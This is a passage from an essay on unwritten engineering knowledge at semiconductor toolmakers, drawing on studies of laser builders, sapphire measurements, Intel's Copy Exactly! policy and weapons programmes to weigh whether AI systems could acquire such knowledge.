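# Tacit engineering knowledge at semiconductor toolmakers and whether AI systems could acquire it

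## What toolmakers' engineers and technicians know that manuals do not say

Semiconductor toolmakers design and build the machines that their customers use in chip factories, called fabs. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print circuit patterns. Lam Research, in the United States, and AMEC, in China, are known mainly for etching machines. A machine comes with manuals, procedures and software, but its makers also know things that none of these contain, and rivals have found this unwritten knowledge hard to copy. If AI systems could acquire it, latecomers might catch up sooner, and toolmakers would lose less when an experienced engineer retires.

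A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition tool first covers the wafer with a thin film. The fab coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine called a scanner projects the pattern onto it. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist. An etch tool, often using a plasma (an electrically charged gas), then removes the film where the resist is gone. The cycle repeats dozens of times for an advanced chip, and each new pattern has to line up with the ones beneath.

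Chipmakers print patterns with light because it doesn't touch the wafer. In the 1950s they tried drawing the patterns by hand, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*, but whatever touched the wafer scratched it, dirtied it or warped the pattern. Modern scanners use either deep ultraviolet light (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The finest DUV scanners hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. Deposition can be just as fine. Atomic layer deposition builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time, and Physics Today's *ASM International's innovative divisions* credits ASM International, the Dutch toolmaker of which ASML was once a division, with pioneering it and bringing it to market.

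### One machine from drawing to repair

Engineers document a design's requirements, interfaces and dimensions, but often not the reasons behind them, such as why they chose one material over another or what else would change if someone replaced it. According to *ASML's MBSE journey* (Roos, 2026), ASML has spent about five years moving its core design information from Word and PowerPoint files into linked models. Rentia Barnard, who works on ASML's business architecture, says there that people interpret the same written requirement differently. She adds that senior systems engineers carry enormous knowledge in their heads and have the least time to learn a new way of recording it. Some have resisted the change, and the company's head of systems architecture expects it to take a few more years.

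Chip designers, who buy from the toolmakers' customers, also leave some of what they know unrecorded. *Academia x Industry* (2026) lists the rationale for timing exceptions and the workarounds for power problems as examples. According to the paper, an AI system without this knowledge may make decisions that violate unstated assumptions.

In module assembly, a drawing gives the part, the screw and the tightening torque, but seldom the order in which to seat the pieces so that they sit flat, or how a properly seated part feels. *Latitude or Latent Control* (Bechky and Chung, 2018) describes this gap at a Silicon Valley toolmaker it calls EquipCo. Beth Bechky spent a year there and helped build the machines, which often took over six months. Managers kept telling assemblers to "build to the print", and one assembler refused to add a missing label because the drawing did not ask for it. Yet most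 assemblers rarely opened the drawings, which they found hard to read. The drawings were often wrong, so technicians often went to colleagues who had built the machine before. When one technician showed an assembler how to fit O-rings, the chamber's rubber seals, another remarked, "She is telling him things that you can't put on the documentation."

That fieldwork is more than twenty years old, and screens have presumably replaced the books of prints. But ASML's difficulties with its design records suggest that the gap still exists.

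Integration joins the modules into one machine. ASML assembles its scanners in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and makes some of the subsystems in Connecticut, California and Taiwan (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020, *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*). Drawings show where each module goes but help less when a part does not fit as drawn. At EquipCo, a technician found that a frame lacked the right holes for a switch on the mechanism that loads wafers. He phoned the engineer to ask where the switch should go, but the engineers had never set a position. A colleague who had built an earlier version showed him where he had put the switch on that one. The first technician proposed turning the mounting plate around, the colleague agreed that this would save some adjusting, and the engineer noted the change on his drawing.

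So one conversation put unwritten knowledge into writing, although Bechky and Chung think that marked-up drawings alone would have conveyed it far less easily. Bechky's earlier paper, *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, helps explain why. Engineers, technicians and assemblers used different language, worked in different places and pictured the product differently, so a drawing that was clear to its author could confuse the person building from it.

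The procedure for installing a machine at a customer's fab lists the connections for power, gas, water and vacuum and the tests the machine must pass, but it cannot cover the oddities of each fab. The floor may shake when a neighbouring pump starts, or only one facilities engineer may know which gas line runs low. Field service engineers, the toolmaker's staff who install and repair machines in customers' fabs, learn these things on site and from one another. In its *Field Service Engineer* advertisement, ASML expects the successful applicant to install, repair and troubleshoot while seeking the expertise of more senior colleagues.

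Process tuning produces a recipe, which is the set of pressure, power, gas flow, temperature and other settings that the tool uses to treat a wafer. The recipe is stored in a file, but people usually keep in their heads which setting to change first when a film comes out too thick at the wafer's edge, and how far the results can vary before anyone should worry. A lot of the knowledge is still written down or logged. *SemiFA* (2026) describes SECS/GEM, the protocol that tools from every major vendor use to send alarms, changes of state, process readings and recipe settings to a fab's computers. ASML's *Customer support* page advertises a vast database of best practices, but it also advertises on-site sessions where the company's staff teach the customer's engineers, which suggests that ASML does not expect the database to be enough on its own.

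Chipmaking machines need repair throughout their working lives, and ASML has thousands of engineers who monitor and repair its systems at customers' sites. The manual lists alarm codes and their remedies, but an experienced engineer also knows which alarms to ignore and what to try when a remedy fails. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside the chip tool industry, on a Bosch production line. A welding station keeps producing scrap even after staff have replaced the electrodes. A keyword search returns more documents about electrodes, while maintenance experts would look for a shift in the welding position, then inspect the shuttle, its correction cylinder and the grippers. Bosch's engineers have put a good deal of such reasoning into maintenance records, and an AI assistant that searches them has been in use on the line for more than eight months.

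### What makes knowledge tacit

Drawings, manuals, recipes and alarm logs are codified knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone has recorded and that can be passed on without the person who first had it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot explain how.

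In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes knowledge that people have not put into words from knowledge that they cannot. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do physically but cannot describe, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society or a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Cyclists also need this kind of knowledge to ride in traffic.

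In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins writes that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping secrets, or the expert may not realize what the newcomer needs to hear. But until somebody spells it out, it feels exactly like other kinds of tacit knowledge, and a learner has to spend time with a person who has it. Collins came to this view after studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and finding that a lot of their tacit knowledge was relational. So a toolmaker's engineer who learned something by working beside a colleague, and believes that nobody could learn it otherwise, may well be mistaken, because how people learned a thing is poor evidence of whether anyone could write it down.

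Collins also insists that the three kinds usually occur together, so the sorting below gives only the main kind in each case.

| Unwritten knowledge | Mainly | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why a designer chose a material | Relational | The designer could explain it but is busy, or nobody asked |
| The order in which to seat parts | Relational | A technician could list the steps |
| The feel of a properly seated part | Somatic | The hand recognizes it, and words convey little |
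| Where the last builder put the switch | Relational | It took one conversation to get it onto the drawing |
| A particular fab's oddities | Relational | Staff could list them, at least a few at a time |
| How much variation is acceptable | Collective | The answer depends on what toolmaker and customer regard as good work |
| Which alarms to ignore | Relational, partly collective | Engineers could list many cases, but what counts as harmless depends on the fab |

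Most of the examples are relational under this sorting, which should encourage anyone who hopes to teach them to an AI system. But the sorting rests on judgement, and examples that are easy to describe in print are likely to be relational for that reason.

A single job can draw on all three kinds of knowledge. Suppose a technician has to realign an optical module, a mounted set of lenses or mirrors, after replacing a part. The procedure names the adjusting screws and the target reading. A colleague knows that the mount creeps for some hours after tightening, so a reading taken immediately will be misleading. That knowledge is relational, and it could be added to the procedure in one line. The skill of turning a screw very slightly and locking it without disturbing the setting is somatic. The technician must then decide whether the remaining error is small enough to hand the machine back,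 or whether to keep the fab waiting for another half-day. That judgment is collective because it depends on what the fab's process engineers will accept and what the technician's colleagues would think of the job.

For the creeping mount, an AI system would need a record or somebody to ask. For the screw, it would need a robot, a motorized adjuster or a person it could direct. On Collins's account, the decision to stop is the hard part. For example, he says machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He claims only that nobody can foresee a way to explain such knowledge, and allows that somebody may find one tomorrow.

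Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. In a company publicity article, Wolff Zatezalo quotes the manager of optical production at ASML's Connecticut plant, who says the polishing process "is not absolute" and that the team has to draw on its skill, knowledge and experience. The remark could describe any of the three kinds. The polishers may have a feel for the glass, or they may remember thousands of cases that nobody has asked them to write down.

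### Secrets, embodied knowledge and missing parts

A rival that has the drawings, or even the machine, but still cannot build a working copy may lack tacit knowledge. Three other things can cause the same failure, and people often call all of them "know-how".

Trade secrets differ from tacit knowledge. A recipe on a locked server is codified, and anyone who copies the file has it. The distinction is slightly blurred, because Collins counts secrecy among the causes of relational tacit knowledge. A workable test is to imagine a thief who takes every file the toolmaker owns. The knowledge the thief gains was secret, and anything the staff use daily that the thief still lacks was tacit.

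Knowledge can also be built into parts, software and production equipment. ASML's San Diego plant uses robotic equipment to melt, polish, dissolve and glue glass into the nozzle of the droplet generator, a component of the EUV light source. Engineers had to work out this process, which the equipment now repeats. Similarly, ASML's software predicts how a scanner's lens, wafer and reticle (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) will heat up in use, and adjusts the lens and stages to compensate. A fab that buys the scanner benefits without learning the method, and a rival that takes it apart may still not know how to make another nozzle.

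The last possible explanation for a failed copy is a missing part. A team might know how to assemble and align a scanner but have no supplier for the lens. Somebody would then have to learn to make lenses, or mirrors for an EUV scanner, since glass absorbs EUV light. That is a separate body of knowledge, and for ASML's scanners it belongs largely to the German optics maker Carl Zeiss. A failed copy is therefore weak evidence about tacit knowledge until someone has ruled out the other explanations.

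### Which knowledge, to what standard, how fast

Whether AI could acquire toolmaking knowledge depends on what counts as acquiring it and on who owns the AI system. For practical purposes, a system has acquired a piece of knowledge if it can do the job, or direct a person or robot that does it, even if it does not work the way a technician works. Collins would object to calling this knowledge, since he holds that machines can do things but should not count as knowing them. A toolmaker can let its AI read the service records and question the staff, while a competitor's AI is limited to patents, publications, purchased machines and whatever former employees will tell it.

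The standard a machine has to meet matters at least as much. A prototype has to work, perhaps for an afternoon, with its builders present, while a production machine has to run day and night at a customer's site, maintained by people who did not build it, and the tenth copy has to match the first. In 2020 ASML gave its scanners' speed as over 250 wafers an hour, or over 6,000 a day without stops. At that rate, a fault that affects one wafer in a thousand would occur at least six times a day, though a demonstration on fifty wafers would probably miss it. EquipCo's routine reflects this difference in standards. Its technicians built several prototypes, correcting the drawings as they went, before they trained the assemblers to take over.

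Two benchmarks for how fast an AI system learns are the time a new engineer takes to become competent and the rate at which the machines change. The second matters because knowledge of one model loses some of its value when the next one ships. If an AI system took ten years to master a scanner, that scanner would be old by then.

There are three views on whether AI systems could acquire this knowledge. The first is that it passes only between people who work together, so an AI system outside the group will learn little beyond what the group has already written down. The second is that AI could learn most of it quickly from documents, sensor data and the experts themselves. The third is that experiments and machine time limit how fast AI can learn, because even a very fast learner has to wait for the next wafer to come out of the tool.

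## The view that toolmaking knowledge passes only between people who work together

People who hold this view argue that experts can't write down everything they know. An engineer who has aligned a hundred optical modules does many things without noticing, so her manual leaves them out, and a newcomer who relies on it gets stuck. Newcomers learn the job beside someone who can already do it, by watching, copying and making mistakes in front of that person. If they are right, a person or machine that tries to learn from outside the group will fail, or will spend years rediscovering what the group already knows.

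The technicians at EquipCo consulted their colleagues before the drawings, as though this view were true. But they never had to do without their colleagues, so their habits can't show that contact was necessary. Better evidence comes from comparing people who tried to copy difficult equipment with its builders' help and people who tried without it. The classic studies of this kind come from laboratories, not from toolmakers.

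### What written instructions leave out

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got beyond about half that. The equipment to build one cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories involved. Because a laser either works or doesn't, he had a clear test of who had learned to build one.

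Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using a considerable published literature, preprints and internal reports. Some of the gaps in these sources were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it.

Other gaps existed because the builders did not understand their own device. One of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a circuit diagram that showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so a person working from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench. That made the lead too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden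 changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser had seen the capacitor hanging upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and built the same frame without visitor or host needing to know anything about inductance.

Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on the equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very accurately. A laboratory that took this seriously found them impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded.

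Chipmakers have the same problem when they move a process from the factory that developed it to the factories that will mass-produce with it. Intel used to let each receiving factory make improvements along the way. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem held up a new factory for three months, and the factories took about a year to reach the same yield (the share of chips that work). For the next generation, Intel introduced a method called Copy Exactly!. The receiving factory must copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. This includes the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them, the revision of each circuit board, the software and the recipe. Intel's suppliers, including toolmakers, must introduce any improvement to their machines on the development line first.

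Engineers then check the match at four levels: the gases, temperatures and power that go into the tool; the film that comes out; test structures on the wafer; and the finished chip. If a film comes out too thick, they must find and remove the difference that caused it rather than adjust a setting to compensate, because the adjustment might upset something that nobody is measuring.

Engineers disliked this. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalls announcing the policy to a meeting of 21 people. They asked if they would get to vote on it, and he said yes, but that he had 22 votes. Engineers also asked whether they could use a different pump, with fewer bends in the vacuum line, if the pressure came out the same. Intel said no, since the pressure might match on a good day and still behave differently while it was changing,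 or when the pump got old. Intel was this strict because barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had begun to affect results, and the length of a cooling hose had once caused a disaster.

Intel had written the recipes, owned the documents and employed the people, yet it still did not trust a process description to contain everything that mattered. This is strong evidence that ordinary documentation is incomplete, at least for chip processes, but weaker evidence that personal contact is the only remedy. Intel did send engineers from each site to audit the other, but it transferred much of the knowledge by copying pipes and matching measurements, without anyone having to understand it. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring of chips from a new factory, engineers reviewed the known exceptions, looked for copying errors and ran a simple experiment. Within a week they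 had found a typing error in a recipe.

An AI system could make that sort of comparison well if somebody had recorded the length of the hose. Copy Exactly! also requires an original that the copier is free to inspect, which a toolmaker's rival does not have.

### What passes between people

All the British laboratories that got a TEA laser working had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins, who gave the laboratories invented names, drew twelve such links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. Baird, the only Scottish university among them, learned from American scientists who had done their doctorates in the same group as one of its staff. Grimbledon, a government defence laboratory, was the hub for the others. It was so far ahead that it had little to lose by helping, while the universities saw one another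 as competitors and shared almost nothing with each other.

Two of the people he interviewed had tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. These are only two anecdotes, but they are hard to explain if contact is just a quicker way of passing on facts. Somebody who has built the laser can presumably answer questions that the learner did not think of beforehand. Contact did not guarantee success, though. Laboratories often failed after a visit and had to go back, and one British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to fire and gave up.

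A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), describes in much more detail what a visit supplies. It follows a group at Glasgow University that tried to settle a dispute over the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q measures how slowly a material stops ringing after something sets it vibrating, and physicists wanted materials with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire's Q reached 400 million. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland had never measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russians.

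To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and watches the vibration die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low. Glasgow scientists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried it with twenty different suspensions over three weeks but measured no more than about 20 million. Checkhov then looked in his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. He brought another one in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

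| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What the group learned from Checkhov | Could a paper have stated it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum | Pump for two and a half hours before each run | Pump for half as long, and save the best vacuum for the last run | Yes |
| Length of the suspension | About as long as in a full-scale detector | As short as possible | Yes |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | Yes |
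| Grease on the thread | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from behind the experimenter's ear | The substance yes, the amount hardly |
| Repeated low readings | Accept the value after several runs agree | Go on making tiny changes for days | Roughly, as a number of runs |

The last column is a judgement, but Collins's own findings support it. He found no sign that Checkhov had passed on the deepest sort of tacit knowledge, the sort people use in speaking their own language. The problem was mostly that neither side knew what the other needed to hear. The Russians had published some of the relevant knowledge. Their book recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, and contained a drawing of a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic one. The right amount of grease is harder to put into words. One of the Glasgow experimenters judged it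 from the look of the band left on the crystal, and could say only that there was "a feel for what's enough".

The visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian result was real, although they saw no high reading during their few days in Moscow, and that belief kept them going through months of failure. Collins proposed that authors could give readers some of the same encouragement in print by reporting how many runs a measurement took at first and how many it takes now. The benefit of visiting is probably smaller in this respect for a company copying a chip tool. The company would already know that ASML's scanners work, because ASML sells them, but it would not know whether a particular step should take ten attempts or a thousand.

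### What outsiders have managed anyway

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the view, because governments have tried to stop people who know how to build them from moving between countries. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked how much tacit knowledge building them requires, in a study that forms a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They drew on the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, and of later programmes, and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff.

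The physics was largely in place when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend not to bother going, because once the plutonium was available the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this growth as a sign of how much more than the written physics a working device required. That seems right, but not all of what was missing was tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on plutonium purification, which the plan had not included. It also discovered that plutonium from reactors differed from the tiny samples physicists had studied, which no expert knew in 1943.

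When the study appeared, five more states had tested nuclear weapons and three others probably had the ability to make them. This seems to refute the idea that the knowledge passes only between people who work together, but the sociologists reply that the later programmes did not really copy. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to reproduce an American design and ended up reinventing much of it. Los Alamos had produced the original in a little over two years, but the two sociologists noted in an article for The Independent that the Soviet copy took four, even though its makers had a detailed description.

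Tacit knowledge cannot account for that whole delay. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium, processing plants, money, specialists in materials, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. A country short of any of these would be slow even with a tutor. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their evidence is not conclusive. They also concede that an earlier programme gives its successors some idea of how hard the task is, that there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon, and that some of the tacit knowledge can come from civilian nuclear power or other military work. The last concession counts against the view that a toolmaker's knowledge is safe from rivals, because a rival can hire people who have built similar machines elsewhere.

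In the other cases, too, some people succeeded without a teacher. In July 1999, only weeks after Glasgow succeeded with Checkhov present, an Australian group reported that it had independently repeated the sapphire result using tungsten wire. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were never more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more complicated version of the TEA laser, though they seem not to have thought of the simpler one. These were all skilled groups working on closely related problems. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes three young physicists whom an American weapons laboratory picked because they knew nothing about weapons. They produced a design using only unclassified material, but nobody built it, so the experiment does not show how they would have fared in a workshop.

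The claim that outsiders fail is therefore too strong. They are often slow, though not always. Because they have less guidance, they need more attempts, so their progress depends heavily on how long each attempt takes and how much it costs.

### Whether the gaps can be closed in writing

The sample of seven laboratories building one type of laser is small, and Collins wrote that it was probably unusually favourable to his argument. The field was new, so the builders had not absorbed its tricks as students, and the tricks showed up in visible hardware. The studies are also old. In 1971, or even 1999, watching another laboratory at work more or less required travelling there. None of the cases shows what would have happened if the Canadians had sent hours of video, or if the Glasgow group could have shown Checkhov every failed run the same day.

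A footnote in the 1974 paper describes something close to a fair test of good documentation. A journal had just printed unusually full instructions for a TEA laser, including scale drawings, directions for making the machining tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how it turned out. The call suggests that even good instructions leave a reader with doubts, but also that settling them may take only a short conversation rather than an apprenticeship.

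The lead, the vacuum, the thread and the short suspension are all relational knowledge in Collins's later scheme, and in most cases somebody eventually wrote them down. Collins and Thorne accept this, but answer that people keep developing new tacit knowledge while the old is being written down, because they keep trying new things, and a tradition that works exists in speech and practice before anybody writes about it. At a toolmaker, this would happen with every new model of machine. An AI system that learned only from finished documents would always be behind the engineers by however long they took to write things down.

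### Language models and closed conversations

Collins and Thorne go further and argue that language models cannot at present reach the collective tacit knowledge of a small group of experts. In their main example, Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard detector design. It was competently written by a professor of physics, but they decided not to pursue it. Collins listed eight reasons for their decision, seven of them from the physicists' own answers. For instance, they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style seemed slightly wrong. He argues that people learn to make such judgements through years of talk inside a group that controls who may join. Language models learn mainly from writing and take no part in that talk.

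The example is less decisive than it looks, because five of the eight reasons concern the author's record, the journal and who cites whom, and a system with access to publication databases could check most of those. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to find similar criteria in the written record, but they say physicists would not be happy to rely on such statistics, which would also rule out every radical new idea.

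In April 2025, they also ran a test using the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant is then more likely to win the car by switching to the remaining box. The researchers set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. The answer from all 20 models was yes. The ten people whose answers the researchers kept all raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat.

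The difference is striking, though the researchers discarded four other human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. The puzzle tests common sense, which isn't limited to a closed group of experts. The models are also now more than a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the puzzle, and said in advance that this would only show that people had written about it. A later model's correct answer to the same puzzle therefore can't count against their view, so a fair test would need new puzzles each time.

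Collins and Thorne also write that language models fail as soon as someone asks a kind of question that the written record does not discuss, but this no longer holds as a general claim. In July 2026 an AI model was used to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, although no text contained the answer (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*). Collins and Thorne do make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress means working through set puzzles. Mathematics may belong there because its results can be checked exactly. Some toolmaking belongs there too, since a gauge can show whether a film is the right thickness, whoever or whatever chose the settings, but there is no such check for deciding whether to hand a realigned machine back to the customer.

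Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have tacit knowledge. Céline Budding has argued that they can. Chuma and colleagues, who design computer memory, think their hardware has counterparts to relational and somatic knowledge but not to collective knowledge, which they place in the human community. This is their interpretation of the design, not an experimental finding about what such a machine can learn.

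For a toolmaker, the most important point in Collins and Thorne may be their concession that the technology is nearing the point where a model could sit in an expert community and pick up understanding from its talk, much as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. Like Collins, the model would lack a general training in physics before the specialist talk began. They also think it would be dangerous to feed models speech from everywhere, because scientists keep their discussions reliable by limiting who takes part. But a toolmaker's engineering group already limits who takes part, and the company could record only its own design reviews and service calls. It also has years of messages between colleagues, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of conversation when the people know each other.

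A toolmaker can therefore largely decide whether its own AI system remains excluded from the group. How well including the system worked would also depend on the engineers. One of the TEA laser builders admitted to telling visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth", and engineers who suspect that a machine is learning their jobs may do the same.

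## The view that AI could learn most of it quickly

People who hold this view accept that toolmakers' engineers know a great deal that their manuals leave out, but they don't think a learner needs years beside those engineers to pick it up. They argue that much of this knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has taken the trouble to write it down, and that machine learning can work out rules that experts follow but can't put into words by analysing what they do. Once one copy of an AI model has learned something, its owner can transfer that knowledge to every other copy. If this view is right, an AI system that could read a toolmaker's records, question its staff and watch them work would learn most of what the staff know long before a new engineer could.

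### Why so much goes unrecorded

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, complained that other economists used the word "tacit" too loosely, for anything that nobody had written down. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, explains that they instead distinguish knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that people could articulate but haven't, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting". They argue that whether people record knowledge they could articulate depends on the costs and benefits those people expect.

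A line in the procedure about the creeping optical mount would help every later technician, so if it is missing, probably nobody has got round to writing it. A note about which gas line runs low in one fab would help only a few people and might be out of date within a year, so an engineer may be sensible not to write it. On this account, people would write down far more if writing took less effort.

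Cowan and colleagues also think that researchers often mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. A group of scientists may know its reference works so well that nobody opens them, so a visitor may conclude that the group's knowledge is unwritten. The Glasgow physicists' trouble with sapphire was partly of this kind, because the Russians had recommended pork fat in print. An AI system that had read everything a toolmaker ever filed should be good at finding such written advice.

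AI could also make this knowledge quicker to record. A system that listened to service calls could draft the missing line about the mount, and the engineer could confirm it in a minute. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent built for this kind of questioning. It starts with only the name and column headings of a company's data table and asks employees what the columns mean. After each answer it scores its own description of the table, lists what is missing, and decides whether to continue with the same person or ask someone else, often a colleague that person has mentioned. In 864 trials it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without speaking to the only specialist, by combining what other people knew.

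But the companies were simulated and their employees were also language models, which may have been more forthcoming than real engineers would be. Everything the agent had to find was a fact that somebody could state.

Other problems would remain. Kimble points out that a group needs agreed terms before it can record what it knows, and settling those is expensive when people disagree. Somebody must then keep the record consistent as the work changes. A company can also record the wrong thing. Xerox's early efforts captured how the company thought people should do the work and ignored what staff had learned by doing it, which later proved vital. An AI system that listened to the repairs themselves might avoid Xerox's mistake, but rivals would still find written knowledge easier to copy.

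Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall argued in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002) that Cowan and colleagues had failed to distinguish knowing facts about the world from having a skill, and had wrongly assumed that writing things down is always progress. They also rejected dividing knowledge into codifiable and uncodifiable, because most useful knowledge is a mixture of the two, and people can rarely write down a whole body of it without losing something.

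The point about mixtures matters most for toolmaking, because a toolmaker that wants a machine to seat parts can't dismiss the feel of a properly seated part as uninteresting, as economists can. The argument from cost therefore supports only the claim that AI could learn what people can state. That would still be a lot, since most of the gaps in toolmakers' drawings and manuals seem to be relational.

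### Learning from what experts do

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to a problem that had held back automation for decades. Programming a computer to do a task required somebody to spell out the rules, and for many tasks even the people who do them don't know the rules. Autor thought this explained why computers had taken over so much routine office and production work, which follows clear procedures, but had not replaced managers or cleaners. He also thought journalists and experts were overestimating how much human work machines would take over.

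Machine learning gets round the paradox because nobody has to state the rules. Engineers collect many examples of a situation and what an expert did in it. A program predicts the expert's actions, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the predictions more accurate. With enough examples, the program can often predict what the expert would do in situations that weren't among the examples. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play the board game Go partly in this way, although the best Go players can't fully explain how they judge a position. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo also practised by playing against itself, and practising on a machine that makes chips would cost much more than practising a board game.

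Learning from examples works only if the examples include whatever the expert was reacting to. Suppose an engineer replaces a pump because it sounds rough. If the service record gives the pump's pressure and temperature but not its sound, the program will find the same readings sometimes followed by a replacement and sometimes not, and it can't learn why. Adding a microphone might help such a system more than interviewing engineers would. Rare faults are also hard to learn, because two or three examples may not reveal a pattern.

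### What a language model learned from maths tutors

If experts' behaviour contains knowledge they fail to state, a model that studies that behaviour should be able to teach beginners something the experts' explanations leave out. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using 700 real conversations from maths tutoring for primary-school children, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Earlier researchers had asked expert teachers how they would have replied to the same mistakes, and had interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say. The researchers turned the interviews into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The guide lists about ten options each for the strategy and the intention.

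Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with both the novices' and the experts' replies, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the thinking process of expert maths teachers. The version they later showed to novices had eight steps, in which the tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the pupil's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, encourages another attempt, checks that the pupil has understood, and ends with some praise.

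They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, and four groups also saw guidance. Each person then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

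| Guidance that the novices saw | Number of novices | Points by which experts scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| Steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.463 |
| The three-step guide from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.429 |
| Steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.088 |

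The novices who saw the eight steps scored about as well as the experts. Their scores were 0.517 points closer to the experts' than those of the novices who saw the guide from the interviews, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, guidance it had drawn freely from the conversations also beat the experts' guide by about a quarter of a point.

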